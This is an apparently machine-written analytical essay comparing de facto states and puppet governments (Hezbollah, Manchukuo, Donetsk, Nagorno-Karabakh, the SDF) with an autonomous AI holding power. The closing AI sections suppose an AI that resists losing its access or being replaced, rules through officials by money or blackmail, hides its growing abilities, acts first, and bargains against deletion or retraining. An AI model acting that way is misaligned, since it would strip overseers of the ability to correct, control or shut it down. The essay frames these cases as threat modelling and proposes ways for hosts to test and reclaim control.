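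Hezbollah formed in the early 1980s, during Lebanon's civil war, to fight Israel's occupation of the south. Iran trained and paid it. Arab News' *US ambassador presses Hezbollah to disarm ‘voluntarily’* notes that it was the only armed group that refused to give up its weapons when the civil war ended in 1990. Syria, which then dominated Lebanon, let it keep them for use against Israel. Hezbollah stayed armed after Israel withdrew in 2000.

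Hezbollah entered parliament in 1992 and the cabinet in 2005. Lebanon divides public offices among its religious communities, and Hezbollah and its ally Amal came to dominate those reserved for Shia Muslims. In 2022 the two parties won all 27 Shia seats in the 128-seat parliament, so a cabinet without them would have trouble claiming to represent the whole country.

Hezbollah and its allies could also use the voting rules in Lebanon's constitution. When ministers cannot agree on a major decision, two-thirds of the cabinet must approve it. In a cabinet of 30, that takes 20 votes, so 11 ministers can block it. If more than a third of the ministers resign, the government falls. Hezbollah and its allies used the resignation rule in January 2011 to bring down Prime Minister Saad Hariri, who would not disown an international tribunal investigating his father's murder.

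Hezbollah meanwhile kept institutions that ministers did not control. It ran clinics and schools, supported the families of dead fighters and rebuilt homes after the 2006 war with Israel. Al-Qard al-Hassan, its lending association, registered as a charity and made interest-free loans against gold without a banking licence. Many Lebanese turned to it after the banks froze their savings in 2019. American officials estimated in 2018 that Iran gave Hezbollah about $700 million a year, so a Lebanese finance minister could not control it by cutting its budget.

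The clearest test of who was in charge in Lebanon came in May 2008, when the cabinet declared Hezbollah's private telephone network illegal and removed the head of airport security, whom it considered too close to the group. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, called this a declaration of war, and his fighters and their allies seized most of west Beirut within about a day. The army, whose soldiers come from every community, stayed out of the fighting for fear of splitting. More than 60 people died. The cabinet withdrew both decisions within about a week, and a settlement negotiated in Qatar gave Hezbollah and its allies eleven of the 30 ministries.

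Hezbollah wanted a veto over decisions about its weapons, and it could have that without running the country. Once the cabinet had backed down, Hezbollah handed its positions in west Beirut to the army and did not try to take over the government.

### The war of 2024 and the order to disarm

In October 2023 Hezbollah began firing on Israel in support of Hamas, without a decision by Lebanon's cabinet. In September 2024 Israel detonated explosives it had hidden in pagers used by Hezbollah's members. Ten days later an Israeli air strike killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah. A ceasefire followed in November, and in December the fall of Syria's government cut Iran's main land route for sending weapons to Hezbollah.

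Parliament then elected Joseph Aoun, the army's commander, as president. Blocking a major decision in the new 24-member cabinet required nine ministers, and Hezbollah and Amal had only four. On 5 August 2025 the cabinet decided that only the state should hold weapons, and it told the army to draw up a plan for this.

The Lebanese army was too optimistic when it announced in January 2026 that it had operational control south of the Litani River, apart from the places Israel still occupied. Hezbollah fired on Israel on 2 March, after the killing of Iran's supreme leader, and Israel's foreign minister said many of the attacks that followed came from south of the river. Hezbollah official Wafic Safa said on television that the group had used the 15 months of ceasefire to build up its missiles, drones and ground forces, according to the United Nations' *Forty-third semi-annual report of the Secretary-General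 to the Security Council* (2026).

On the day of the first attack, Lebanon's cabinet banned all of Hezbollah's military and security activities and ordered the group to surrender its weapons and limit itself to politics. L'Orient Today's *Government announces total ban on any military activity by Hezbollah* reported that Hezbollah objected to the wording but did not intend to withdraw its two ministers from the government.

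Israel invaded again, and by late June the war had killed more than 4,200 people in Lebanon. On 26 June Lebanon, Israel and the United States signed a framework under which the Lebanese army would take over "pilot zones" one at a time. Israeli troops would gradually leave once inspections showed that armed groups there had disarmed. A Hezbollah member of parliament warned that enforcing this would mean civil war, according to Security Council Report's *Lebanon* (2026).

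The Lebanese army has the same fear. L'Orient-Le Jour's *L'armée libanaise peut-elle réellement désarmer le Hezbollah ?* (2026) reports that it has 80,000 soldiers but limited means. By mid-November nobody had certified any of the initial zones as disarmed, and the parties had not agreed on an independent body to check them, according to Eurasia Review's *A Little Headroom In Lebanon*. Israel wants disarmament before it withdraws, while Hezbollah wants withdrawal before it will discuss disarmament. Pakistan Today's *Aoun sets terms for Hezbollah disarmament* (2026) reports that President Aoun has also made Israeli withdrawal a condition, along with army control and state-run reconstruction.

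The government has had more success in court. In October security forces stopped a truck carrying a reported 500 to 780 kilograms of Hezbollah explosives toward Beirut. Hezbollah had moved weapons freely through parts of Lebanon for decades until the March ban, according to Naharnet's *Cabinet refers Dahr al-Baidar case to Judicial Council* (2026). Prosecutors charged 13 people, and on 1 December the cabinet sent the case to the Judicial Council, a special court for state security whose rulings are final.

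Hezbollah's two ministers walked out, and its supporters blocked roads around Beirut with trucks and burning tyres, according to Khaleej Times' *Lebanon govt hardens stance on Hezbollah; soldier killed in street protests* (2026). A car hit and killed a soldier during the unrest, though a security official said the driver was fleeing a checkpoint over an unrelated matter. By the next day the city was largely calm and the decision stood, whereas in 2008 Hezbollah had responded to an unwelcome cabinet decision by capturing half the capital.

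A senior official quoted in Ya Libnan's *Can Lebanon now disarm Hezbollah after the shift in balance of power* (2026) admitted that the government could not have acted without that shift and foreign pressure. He also credited new appointments in the army and security agencies. The government still cannot disarm Hezbollah, although it can now defy the group in court.

### What Hezbollah gained and what exposed it

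Hezbollah avoided most of the problems of a de facto state by working inside the recognized Lebanese state. Its supporters travelled on Lebanese passports, and its ministers met foreign officials as members of a recognized government. The state paid for roads, embassies and most public salaries, and took the blame when its finances collapsed. In 2013 the European Union listed only Hezbollah's military wing as a terrorist organization, partly so that EU diplomats could keep talking to Hezbollah's politicians.

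Hezbollah never held Lebanon's legal authority. Once Hezbollah lost its blocking minority in the cabinet, other ministers could use that authority to outlaw its army, prosecute its members and negotiate with its enemy, Israel. The state that a de facto state broke away from can pass such laws too, but it has no police inside the territory, while Lebanon had soldiers at checkpoints on the roads Hezbollah used.

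Hezbollah's military losses had other causes. It joined a war against a much stronger enemy, relied on a supply route through another country, and bought pagers without detecting the explosives hidden inside them. Its separate communications network made it less dependent on Lebanese ministers but did not protect it from Israeli intelligence.

### An AI inside a government

An AI embedded in a ministry could rely on the international recognition of its host state, as Hezbollah did in Lebanon. International law has no category for a state that an AI partly runs. Governments that accepted a Somali administration confined to part of one city would be unlikely to look closely at how a ministry reached its decisions. A weak state would be especially exposed because it has few officials who could check the system's work.

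An AI has influence if officials usually follow its advice, but it controls a decision if they cannot make a different one and have it carried out. The difference may stay hidden until officials disagree with the AI, as it did in Lebanon until the cabinet acted against Hezbollah's telephone network in 2008. A ministry could find out earlier by sometimes rejecting a recommendation and checking whether staff and computers carry out the minister's choice.

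It would have to choose those tests carefully. Hezbollah let other parties decide a great deal, but not what would happen to its weapons. An AI might likewise follow every instruction about pensions and resist only instructions to reduce its access to computers or prepare to replace it.

Lebanon's experience suggests how a host could take power back. The government first needed security chiefs it could trust and a cabinet that Hezbollah could not block. A ministry would similarly need to make decisions about the AI without using it, and to give the ministry's passwords and payment approvals to people who did not depend on the AI. The ministry could then reclaim one department at a time, after agreeing on outside inspectors. Lebanon started its pilot disarmament zones without agreeing on inspectors, and cannot show that any of them is disarmed.

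An AI would be easier to remove in some respects. It would have no voters and no religious community that feared losing its protector, so a minister who cancelled its permissions would be less likely to start a civil war. Checking that the removal had worked would be harder, because soldiers can find half a tonne of explosives in a truck, but an AI might leave behind a hidden account that no inspector thought to look for. Safa's account of the ceasefire is a reason not to treat a quiet period as proof of success.

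## Puppet states and front governments

The outside power behind a puppet state controls a territory without openly taking responsibility for it. To keep up the appearance of local rule, it has to hide its role from foreign governments while making sure local officials still obey. Lebanese voters, by contrast, knew which ministers belonged to Hezbollah.

### How Japan built Manchukuo

Japan owned the main railway in southern Manchuria, in north-east China, and kept about 10,000 soldiers, the Kwantung Army, to guard it. On 18 September 1931, officers of this army blew up a short piece of track near Mukden, blamed Chinese troops, and began seizing the region.

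The International Military Tribunal for the Far East, which tried Japan's leaders after the Second World War, described how the Japanese army then assembled a government. The Chinese governor in Mukden refused to set up a new administration, so the army imprisoned him and made a Japanese colonel, Kenji Doihara, the city's mayor. It also created a Self-Government Guiding Board to spread an independence movement. The board had a Chinese chairman, but about 90 percent of its staff were Japanese.

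The army feared that the Chinese officials it had appointed would conspire with Manchuria's former ruler, Marshal Zhang Xueliang, so it decided to put a better-known man, Puyi, above them. Puyi had been China's last emperor as a child. Doihara went to Tianjin to fetch him, planning to present his return as an answer to popular demand. While Puyi hesitated, he received threatening letters and a bomb hidden in a basket of fruit, and Doihara organized a riot in the city. Puyi left by boat on 10 November. Five days later Japan's war minister told the army to keep Puyi out of politics for the time being, because his sudden appearance might arouse suspicion abroad.

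Manchukuo declared independence in March 1932 with Puyi as chief executive, and he became its emperor two years later. Most of its ministers were Chinese, but Japanese vice-ministers ran the ministries, wrote orders for the ministers to sign, and met regularly to settle policy before the cabinet discussed it. A Japanese official headed the General Affairs Board, which controlled budgets and appointments. The Kwantung Army supervised these officials through what it called "internal guidance", and its commander was also Japan's ambassador. Puyi had agreed in a secret letter that nobody could dismiss a Japanese official without the commander's consent, so ministers could not remove their vice-ministers on their own authority.

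Japan's government had trouble controlling the army too. In September 1931 the cabinet decided not to widen the fighting. The war minister showed the prime minister maps with a line that the army would not cross, but the army crossed it almost every day. According to the tribunal, rumours that the army would declare itself independent of Japan and carry on alone appear to have changed the government's attitude.

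### The Lytton Report and non-recognition

China appealed to the League of Nations, which sent a commission led by a British peer, Lord Lytton. The commission's report appeared in October 1932. Time reported that month that the commission had found Japanese troops and officials essential to forming the new state, which had not come from "a genuine and spontaneous independence movement". According to *Manchurian Dispute*, a newspaper article from that December, the commission also found no general Chinese support for the government, which local people regarded as a Japanese instrument.

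The commission had received about 1,550 letters in Chinese, and all but two were hostile to Manchukuo. In its official reply, the Japanese Government complained that the commission had relied on newspaper articles, private conversations and letters from casual correspondents. This is a fair objection to using the letters to measure public opinion, since people with complaints are more likely to write. But the findings about troops and Japanese officials did not depend on the letters.

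The United States had already announced in January 1932 that it would not recognize changes made in breach of the treaty against war, a policy named after its secretary of state, Henry Stimson. The League followed the report's advice and also refused to recognize Manchukuo, as the Library of Congress notes. Japan then left the League. Despite non-recognition, Manchukuo lasted until Soviet troops invaded in August 1945. Governments also applied the policy inconsistently. El Salvador recognized Manchukuo in 1934, Italy and Germany later did the same, and the Soviet Union sold it a railway in 1935.

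### The Donetsk People's Republic

Separatists declared the Donetsk People's Republic in eastern Ukraine in April 2014. Its first prime minister, Alexander Borodai, and its military commander, Igor Girkin, were Russian citizens from Moscow, and Girkin had served in Russia's security service. In August a local man, Alexander Zakharchenko, replaced Borodai, which made the leadership look more Ukrainian. In 2016 hackers published emails from the office of Vladislav Surkov, the Putin adviser who oversaw the region. The emails included a list of recommended candidates for the republic's government, dated a few days before that government took office. The Kremlin disputed that the emails were genuine.

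From 2015, Russian money paid most of the republic's pensions and public salaries. The European Court of Human Rights concluded in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) that Russia also directed the war. It found that senior Russian officers had held command posts among the separatists from the outset, and that Russia had sent orders on strategic matters and supplied weapons on a large scale. When Ukrainian forces were regaining ground in the summer of 2014, the separatists asked for artillery and Russia provided it.

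For eight years Russia denied running the Donetsk People's Republic and insisted that Ukraine negotiate with the republic's leaders. On 18 February 2022 its head, Denis Pushilin, published a video ordering an urgent evacuation because of a supposedly imminent Ukrainian attack. The file's metadata showed that he had recorded it two days earlier. Russia recognized the republic on 21 February, invaded Ukraine three days later, and annexed the region that September.

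### Telling a puppet from a client

Abkhazia also depends on a patron, but its leaders have kept more freedom than those of Manchukuo or Donetsk.

| | Manchukuo | Donetsk | Abkhazia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Japanese officers | Local separatists and Russian citizens, under Russian coordination by May 2014 | Abkhaz leaders, with some outside help |
| Choice of leaders | The Kwantung Army | Russia, on the available evidence | Voters, who rejected Moscow's candidate in 2004 |
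| Outsiders in key posts | Throughout the government | Early leaders and military commanders | Recent heads of the general staff |
| Main source of budget | Largely local taxes | Russia | About half from Russia in 2025 |
| Important refusals | None known | None known | Parts of the 2014 treaty; the 2024 investment agreement |

The most useful sign of a government's independence is whether it has ever refused its sponsor something important and stayed in office. This can mislead, because leaders who share their sponsor's aims may never have a reason to refuse. Funding is a poor guide. Manchukuo raised much of its own revenue but had far less independence than Abkhazia. Foreign officers in senior posts are not decisive either, since Abkhazia has had them.

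### What courts mean by control

A court has to decide the narrower question of whether a state is responsible for a particular act. Courts have used several tests, and they use "effective control" to mean two different things.

The strictest test comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had armed, trained and paid the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court first considered whether the Contras depended so completely on the United States that the law should treat them as part of its government, and decided they did not. It then considered whether the United States had effective control of the specific operations in which the Contras committed abuses, since general influence over the group was not enough. The court held the United States responsible for its own conduct, such as arming the rebels, but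 not for their abuses.

In *Artificial intelligence as a new actor of international security*, Antunes explains the result by distinguishing operational from functional autonomy. A group has operational autonomy if it has its own weapons and supplies, and functional autonomy if it decides how to use them. The Contras lacked operational autonomy but kept enough functional autonomy to remain responsible for their abuses.

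In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found this test too strict for an organized army. In the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, it asked instead whether Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb forces, meaning that it supported them and helped to organize, coordinate or plan their military operations. Yugoslavia did not need to have ordered each crime. In 2007 the International Court of Justice rejected the overall control test for deciding when a state is responsible, and held that Serbia had not committed the Srebrenica genocide but had failed to prevent it.

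The European Court of Human Rights looks first at who controls the territory. Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, could not return to her land in Northern Cyprus. In 1996 the court held Turkey responsible because its large army there gave it effective overall control of the area. She did not have to prove that Turkey directed each decision of the local authorities. In *Ilaşcu* (2004) the court held Russia responsible for the treatment of four prisoners in Transnistria. Russia had far fewer troops there, but the court found that the region survived because of Russian military, economic and political support. The court also found that Moldova, the parent state, had not done enough to get the prisoners released.

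In its 2025 judgment on Ukraine, the court went further and held that the separatists in Donetsk and Luhansk were in effect organs of the Russian state from 11 May 2014, because they depended on it completely and were "a mere instrument" of it. The judges reasoned that states could otherwise escape their obligations by acting through entities whose independence was "purely fictitious". Antunes had written that no group had ever met this test of complete dependence.

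The court also extended its jurisdiction to attacks outside the areas Russia held. In a 2021 case about the war in Georgia, it had ruled that nobody was in control during the chaos of active fighting. Strasbourg Observers (2025), a legal blog, calls the new ruling a watershed. It may change little for the victims, because enforcement against Russia remains severely limited (OSW, 2025).

The tests can lead to very different results on the same facts. Suppose a militia in a breakaway region arrests a shopkeeper and beats him. A neighbouring state keeps 5,000 soldiers there, pays and arms the militia, and helps plan its campaigns, but knew nothing about the arrest.

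| Test | What the court asks | Is the neighbour responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete dependence | Is the militia merely the state's instrument? | Only with proof that it makes no real choices of its own |
| Effective control (*Nicaragua*) | Did the state direct this operation? | No |
| Overall control (*Tadić*) | Does the state support the militia and help plan its operations? | Yes |
| Control of the area (*Loizidou*, *Ilaşcu*) | Do the state's troops or support keep the local authorities in power? | Probably |

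### A state that blames an AI

A government could use an AI to attack another country and then claim that the AI acted alone. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* states that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state, and that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm. This is too broad. If soldiers launch an AI system against a foreign power grid, the attack is the state's act, just as a missile strike would be.

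International law also holds a state responsible when its officials exceed or disobey orders, so Japan could not have escaped blame for the Kwantung Army's actions by pointing to the cabinet's resolution. Lawyers might still argue over whether an action that no official intended or could have predicted counts as the army's conduct.

The defence would be stronger for a state that sheltered an autonomous AI without directing it. Under the *Nicaragua* test, the state could admit supplying the computers but deny ordering the attack. The AI would depend completely on its host, but the test of complete dependence also requires control, and an autonomous AI is by definition not under its host's control. In Antunes's terms, the AI would have functional but not operational autonomy, like the Contras. Antunes warns that states could use "autonomous" AI to evade responsibility, as some already use private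 military companies.

This gives a state a reason to supervise its AI badly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) identifies the same problem in private law, where an operator could avoid liability for an AI agent by failing to control it. It proposes barring agents from doing business unless they are registered to a legally responsible person. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on the law of agency, under which people who choose to act through an agent bear the foreseeable consequences. The European Court's remark about fictitious independence also supports holding the state responsible, but it concerned separatists whom Russia actually controlled.

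A duty of due diligence would close part of the gap. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, without deciding who had laid them. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. According to Just Security, international law arguably requires similar care from states that allow people to develop or deploy AI agents on their territory. An injured country would have to show only that the host knew, or should have known, about the danger and failed to take reasonable steps. But the host would be responsible only for its own negligence, not for the attack, and governments disagree about how far this duty binds them online.

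Rules against foreign interference have a similar weakness because they assume that someone is giving directions. In *Algorithmic Foreign Influence*, Toma (2025) describes how TikTok's recommendation system spread ethnic hate speech before Kenya's 2022 election, with no sign of instructions from a foreign government. Toma would regulate such systems by their effects and place the duties on developers and operators. That could work for TikTok, but an autonomous AI might no longer have an operator to regulate.

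### An AI behind human officeholders

An AI might also rule through ministers or executives who appeared to make their own decisions. The signs that exposed Manchukuo would be harder to find, because an AI has no nationality and would bring no army. The most useful sign would be a division like Manchukuo's between ministers and deputies. An official who cannot replace the system that writes her orders is in much the same position as Puyi's ministers. Records of when and where a decision was drafted could also help, as the data in Pushilin's video did.

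Similar wording across many offices would prove little, because thousands of officials may use the same commercial product. Investigators would learn more from officials' unexplained income and from what happened to those who rejected the AI's advice. Proof could still come late. Journalists described Russia's role in Donetsk within weeks, but the European Court did not rule that Russia controlled the area until January 2023, according to a summary by the Ukrainian human rights group UHHRU.

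Defectors might reveal an AI's role sooner. General Ma Zhanshan became Manchukuo's war minister in March 1932, but within weeks he took Japanese money and supplies and went back to fighting Japan. Girkin lost his command in Donetsk in August 2014 and told a Russian newspaper that November that he had pulled the trigger of the war. Each front government needed people with local standing or military skill, which made them dangerous when they left.

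Japan and Russia could keep most of their agents obedient because they had soldiers nearby. An AI would have to rely on money, blackmail or belief in its cause. Its agents would have reason to distrust one another, since any of them could confess and ask the police for protection. Governments could increase this mistrust by promising leniency to the first agent who came forward, as competition authorities do with price-fixing cartels.

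People can defect only if they know whom they are working for. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that courts may come to expect people who carry out tasks for AI agents to take reasonable care, such as by checking before they accept a huge money transfer. Such a duty would give unwitting helpers a reason to find out who was instructing them.

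## How de facto states end

Manchukuo ended when Soviet troops invaded it, and the Donetsk People's Republic ended when Russia annexed it. A more independent de facto state usually ends through a war or a bargain with its parent state. Florea's data cover what had become of 34 de facto states by 2011.

| Outcome | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The parent state retook it by force | 6 | Tamil Eelam in Sri Lanka, 2009 |
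| It rejoined the parent state by agreement | 6 | Aceh in Indonesia, 2005 |
| It became a recognized state | 4 | Eritrea, 1993 |
| It still existed | 18 | Northern Cyprus |

Of the 34 de facto states, 16 had ended, 12 of them by returning to the parent state. The other 18 still existed, although a settlement might have spared both sides decades of military spending and lost trade.

### Why bargains fail

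Florea's explanation starts from a commitment problem. Two sides may both prefer a bargain to war but fail to reach one because neither can trust the other to keep it once the balance of power shifts.

Suppose a region and its parent state dispute who gets the revenue from a mine, which will be $100 million a year for the next ten years, or $1 billion in total. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side $100 million. Each can therefore expect $400 million from fighting. An equal split would give each $500 million, so both should prefer to split.

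But the parent state insists that the region disarm. A year later, the region's chance of winning a war has fallen to 10 percent. With $900 million still at stake, it could expect only $90 million from a war that would cost it $100 million. The parent state can now stop paying, because the region has no reason to fight. The region has received only $50 million from a deal that promised $500 million. If its leaders foresee this, they keep their army and refuse the deal.

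Power can also shift toward the region. A parent state that expects the region to gain a strong patron or wide recognition has a reason to attack before that happens.

Florea argues that four factors explain much of the difference in outcomes: outside military support, how much the separatists govern, divisions among them, and the number of people in the parent state who can veto a settlement. The direction of each factor's effect is hard to predict. A patron's troops deter an attack but also reduce the separatists' need to compromise. A working government makes independence more attractive, but it also gives the parent state a partner who can carry out a deal. Divisions among the separatists make it easier to defeat them one faction at a time, but also make it harder to find an agreement that satisfies them all.

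Thirty-four cases are too few to separate these effects with much confidence. A common rule of thumb for this kind of statistics is to have about ten events per explanatory factor, so four factors would need about 40 endings of each kind. Florea's data include six conquests and six agreements. A different outcome in one of the conquest cases could change the estimates noticeably.

### Foreign rivals and human rights treaties

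*International Influences on the Survival of Territorial Non-state Actors* (Kenwick and Lemke, 2023) uses a wider definition and so covers more cases. It includes 145 "territorial contenders" in developing countries between 1948 and 2010, meaning any political entity that controlled a populated part of a recognized state, whether or not it wanted independence. Governments regained the territory of 50 contenders by force and 43 by agreement, and 27 contenders still existed in 2010. The rest became states or lost their territory to another contender. The average contender lasted about ten years.

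Kenwick and Lemke assume that a government would rather conquer a contender than bargain with it, because concessions encourage other groups to seize land, and would rather bargain with it than tolerate it. They focus on two international influences that can stop governments from getting what they want. A foreign rival can arm a contender or persuade it not to settle. Human rights treaties can make repression riskier for a government, because contenders can show abuses to journalists and activists, who can take the government to court for breaking its commitments.

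They separately estimated the yearly risk of each kind of ending, controlling for factors such as the government's strength and foreign military support for the contender.

| | Risk of ending by agreement | Risk of ending by force |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional foreign rival of the government | 38% lower (plausible range 3% to 60%) | 31% lower (plausible range 2% to 51%) |
| Much deeper commitment to human rights treaties (one standard deviation) | At least 169% higher, but in the fullest model only for the first few years | No clear effect |

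The ranges are wide, and the effect of rivals on conquest disappeared when Kenwick and Lemke compared contenders only within the same country. Governments that sign many treaties may also be more willing to negotiate in the first place. The finding that rivals obstruct agreements is better supported, because it appeared in both of the study's main methods.

The case of India's Maoist rebels, the Naxalites, shows how limited legal pressure can be. In 2011 India's Supreme Court ordered the disarming of tribal militias that the authorities had used against the rebels. The government lost one of its weapons but kept trying to defeat the rebels by force.

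Florea broadly agrees with Kenwick and Lemke that outsiders influence how de facto states end. Kenwick and Lemke's findings are harder to apply to separatists, because their larger sample also includes rebels who wanted to rule the whole country and groups that wanted only to be left alone.

### The survivors since 2011

At most 17 of the 18 de facto states that Florea counted as surviving are left, because Azerbaijan has since retaken Nagorno-Karabakh. Abkhazia, South Ossetia, Transnistria, Northern Cyprus, Somaliland and Taiwan still exist. The exact total depends on the classification of smaller and less-studied regions, and the De Facto State Research Unit's dataset stops in 2017.

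Donetsk and Luhansk both appeared and disappeared after Florea's period, and none of his four outcomes covers annexation by a sponsor.

### Nagorno-Karabakh

As the Soviet Union broke up, Karabakh's Armenians fought to leave Azerbaijan. By the ceasefire of May 1994, they and Armenia held most of the enclave and all or part of seven surrounding districts, and hundreds of thousands of Azerbaijanis had fled. Mediators later proposed that the Armenians return the districts and that a vote eventually settle the enclave's status. But the districts were the Armenians' main protection, and Azerbaijan did not want to promise a vote it expected to lose.

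The balance of power then shifted toward Azerbaijan. From 2006 a new pipeline carried its oil to the Mediterranean, and for some years Azerbaijan spent more on its armed forces than Armenia's government spent in total. No agreement could have stopped Azerbaijan from growing richer, and the Armenians could not be sure how it would use the money.

Azerbaijan attacked Karabakh on 27 September 2020. Its Turkish and Israeli drones destroyed Armenian tanks and air defences, and after six weeks its troops captured Shusha, a town overlooking the region's capital. Roughly 7,000 people died. Under a Russian-brokered ceasefire, the Armenians kept only part of the enclave, with Russian peacekeepers and a single road to Armenia.

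In December 2022 Azerbaijanis who described themselves as environmental activists blocked that road. The International Court of Justice ordered Azerbaijan in February 2023 to ensure free movement along it, but Azerbaijan set up a checkpoint in April and stopped nearly all supplies from mid-June. Residents ran short of food, medicine and fuel. Azerbaijan denied that this was a blockade and offered to send goods by another road through its own territory. Karabakh's leaders long refused this offer because they feared becoming dependent on Azerbaijan.

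Azerbaijan attacked again on 19 September 2023, and Karabakh's leaders agreed to disarm about 24 hours later. Around 200 people died on each side. Azerbaijan promised equal rights to Armenians who stayed, but few residents believed a government that had just cut off their food. More than 100,000 people, nearly the whole population, left for Armenia within about ten days. Karabakh's president signed a decree dissolving its institutions, and Azerbaijan arrested several former leaders and put them on trial.

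Armenia did not fight, because its army had not recovered from the 2020 war. Azerbaijani troops had attacked Armenia itself in September 2022 and killed about 200 of its soldiers, and the Russian-led alliance Armenia belonged to had sent no troops. A war over Karabakh would have put Armenia's own territory at risk for land that its prime minister had already said he was ready to recognize as Azerbaijan's.

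The Russian peacekeepers were too few to stop an army, and Azerbaijan had never agreed to a mandate setting out when they could use force. Russia was also fighting in Ukraine and needed good relations with Azerbaijan and Turkey to trade despite sanctions. Azerbaijani fire killed several peacekeepers, including their deputy commander, during the offensive, but Russia accepted an apology. The force left in 2024, more than a year before its first term was due to end.

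### North-east Syria

The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), the army of Syria's Kurdish-led administration, was America's main partner against Islamic State and once held about a quarter of the country, according to the Associated Press's *Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces group says it has dissolved* (2026). But the United States never supported the SDF's goal of autonomy, as Middle East Online's *Kurdish retreat marks nearly full return of Syria to central authority* points out.

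This mattered after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The United States became friendly with the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, and needed the SDF less. On 10 March 2025 the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, agreed to merge the region's military and civilian institutions with the Syrian state by the end of the year. *From agreement to dissolution* (Alalouni, 2026), an article by Syria's state news agency, says the government was also to take over border crossings, an airport, and oil and gas fields.

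The SDF and the government could not agree by the deadline on how to merge their armies. The SDF wanted to join as a unit, but the government wanted SDF fighters to join as individuals, which would make it much harder for them to fight together again if the government broke its promises.

In January 2026 government forces captured two Kurdish neighbourhoods in Aleppo and then pushed the SDF back across the Euphrates. Balanche reports in *Offensive against SDF January 18* that the SDF abandoned the whole Euphrates valley within 24 hours and that its Arab militias deserted in the first skirmishes. Many of the Arabs the SDF had governed had little loyalty to a Kurdish leadership once another ruler was available.

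Chatham House's *What recent developments in Syria mean for the Kurds* (2026) reports that on 18 January Abdi accepted that his fighters would join as individuals. He then went to Damascus and asked to regain authority over three provinces, two of which he had just lost. According to the Middle East Institute's *Integration or conflict in northeastern Syria*, the request caused such dismay that the American envoy, Tom Barrack, left the meeting early. The next day Barrack said publicly that the SDF's original purpose had "largely expired".

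A fuller agreement on 29 January set out a phased handover, and government security forces entered the city of Hasakah on 2 February. The Straits Times' *Syria's Kurdish-led SDF dissolves as part of integration with Damascus* (2026) reports that the commander of the main Kurdish militia became a deputy defence minister in March. On 25 August Abdi announced that the SDF no longer existed as an independent force. Hürriyet Daily News' *SDF formally dissolves after integration into Syrian state* adds that he also dissolved the autonomous administration.

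The SDF gave up its main demand after losing most of its land, so Barrack's description of the outcome as integration without winners and losers is hard to accept. The Kurds did gain from a decree al-Sharaa issued during the January fighting, which made Kurdish an official language and restored citizenship to tens of thousands of people who had lost it after a 1962 census. But a president can withdraw a decree, and *SDF integration into Syrian state marks milestone but key tensions unresolved* (Aldroubi, 2026) reports that Kurdish rights were still not in the constitution that August. The Kurds have given up the army that could have defended those rights, which makes this a clear case of the commitment problem.

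### What keeps other conflicts frozen

In a frozen conflict, most of the fighting has stopped but the two sides have not settled their dispute. Karabakh was a standard example until war resumed there in 2020, so a frozen conflict is not necessarily stable.

Some conflicts stay frozen because the parent state would lose a war. Georgia and Cyprus would have to fight the troops of the breakaway region's patron, and Somalia is too weak to retake Somaliland. Moldova could perhaps defeat Transnistria's forces, but it would risk a war with Russia, and it can hope instead that economic pressure will bring the region back.

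This explains why parent states do not attack, but not why they fail to reach a settlement. A patron may prefer the dispute to continue. Russia has influence over Georgia and Moldova partly because it can offer or withhold help with their lost regions. Kenwick and Lemke's finding that foreign rivals obstruct agreements fits these cases well.

Voters can also block a settlement. In April 2004 the two communities in Cyprus voted on a UN plan to reunite the island. About 65 percent of Turkish Cypriots accepted it, but 76 percent of Greek Cypriots rejected it. The Republic of Cyprus was due to join the European Union a week later whatever the result, so Greek Cypriots could reject the plan without losing membership. Many also doubted that Turkey would withdraw its troops on the promised timetable.

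Such a stalemate lasts only while neither side expects to gain much by breaking it. In Karabakh, the parent state grew stronger and the patron weaker. In Syria, the United States came to prefer the government to its partner, the SDF. Abkhazia and Northern Cyprus look safer because their patrons still have large forces there and strategic reasons to stay. Transnistria looks less secure because Russia has trouble even paying for the region's gas.

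### How an AI's power could end

Each of these outcomes has a counterpart for an autonomous AI.

| De facto state | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|
| The parent state retakes it by force | Authorities seize its machines or shut them down |
| It rejoins the parent state by agreement | It returns control to people on agreed terms |
| The conflict freezes | People cannot safely stop it, and it does not expand |
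| It becomes a recognized state | A law or treaty gives it an accepted status |

Governments would have even more reason to prefer force against an AI than against separatists. Shutting down a data centre would not have to kill anyone or drive 100,000 people from their homes, and human rights treaties do not protect software. Concessions to one AI might also encourage others to resist, just as Kenwick and Lemke assume that a deal with one contender encourages others. The main reasons to hold back would be damage to services people need and doubt about whether the authorities had found every copy of the AI.

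A negotiated return would probably need both a credible threat of force and some concessions, as in Syria, where Abdi's officers received posts in the army and Kurdish civilians received legal rights. An AI might accept a limited role under supervision, or a promise that nobody would delete or retrain it. But it could not enforce that promise after giving up its machines, and people could not be sure it had given up all of them.

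Fast growth would make this commitment problem worse. Azerbaijan took 26 years to go from defeat to victory, which left a long period when both sides could live with the ceasefire. If an AI's abilities could grow as much in a few months, officials who could tolerate it today would have to consider what it might do next year. Even a sincere promise of restraint would be weak evidence, because the AI might later be able to take things it could not take when it promised. The officials would therefore have a reason to act early, and an AI that planned ahead would expect this and might hide its progress or act first.

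The balance of power could also shift against the AI. Competing developers might build better systems, or investigators might learn how to find its copies. An AI that expected to weaken would have a reason to bargain while it was strong, as Karabakh's leaders arguably should have done in the 1990s. It would also have a reason to use its power before losing it.

An AI needs chips and electricity to run more copies of itself or train a better version, so a host state that could count the chips and limit the power supply could slow the AI's growth enough for a bargain to hold. Karabakh's mediators had no comparable way to limit Azerbaijan's oil income or the weapons it bought. The host state would have to impose its limits before the AI could obtain computers elsewhere, and they would not stop the AI from finding better ways to use the machines it already had.

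For the same reason, a frozen conflict with a fast-growing AI would probably not last. A legal status that both sides accepted could last longer, but only if both still preferred it after their relative power changed. Governments could repeal a law that protected a weak AI, and a much stronger AI could ignore the duties attached to its status.

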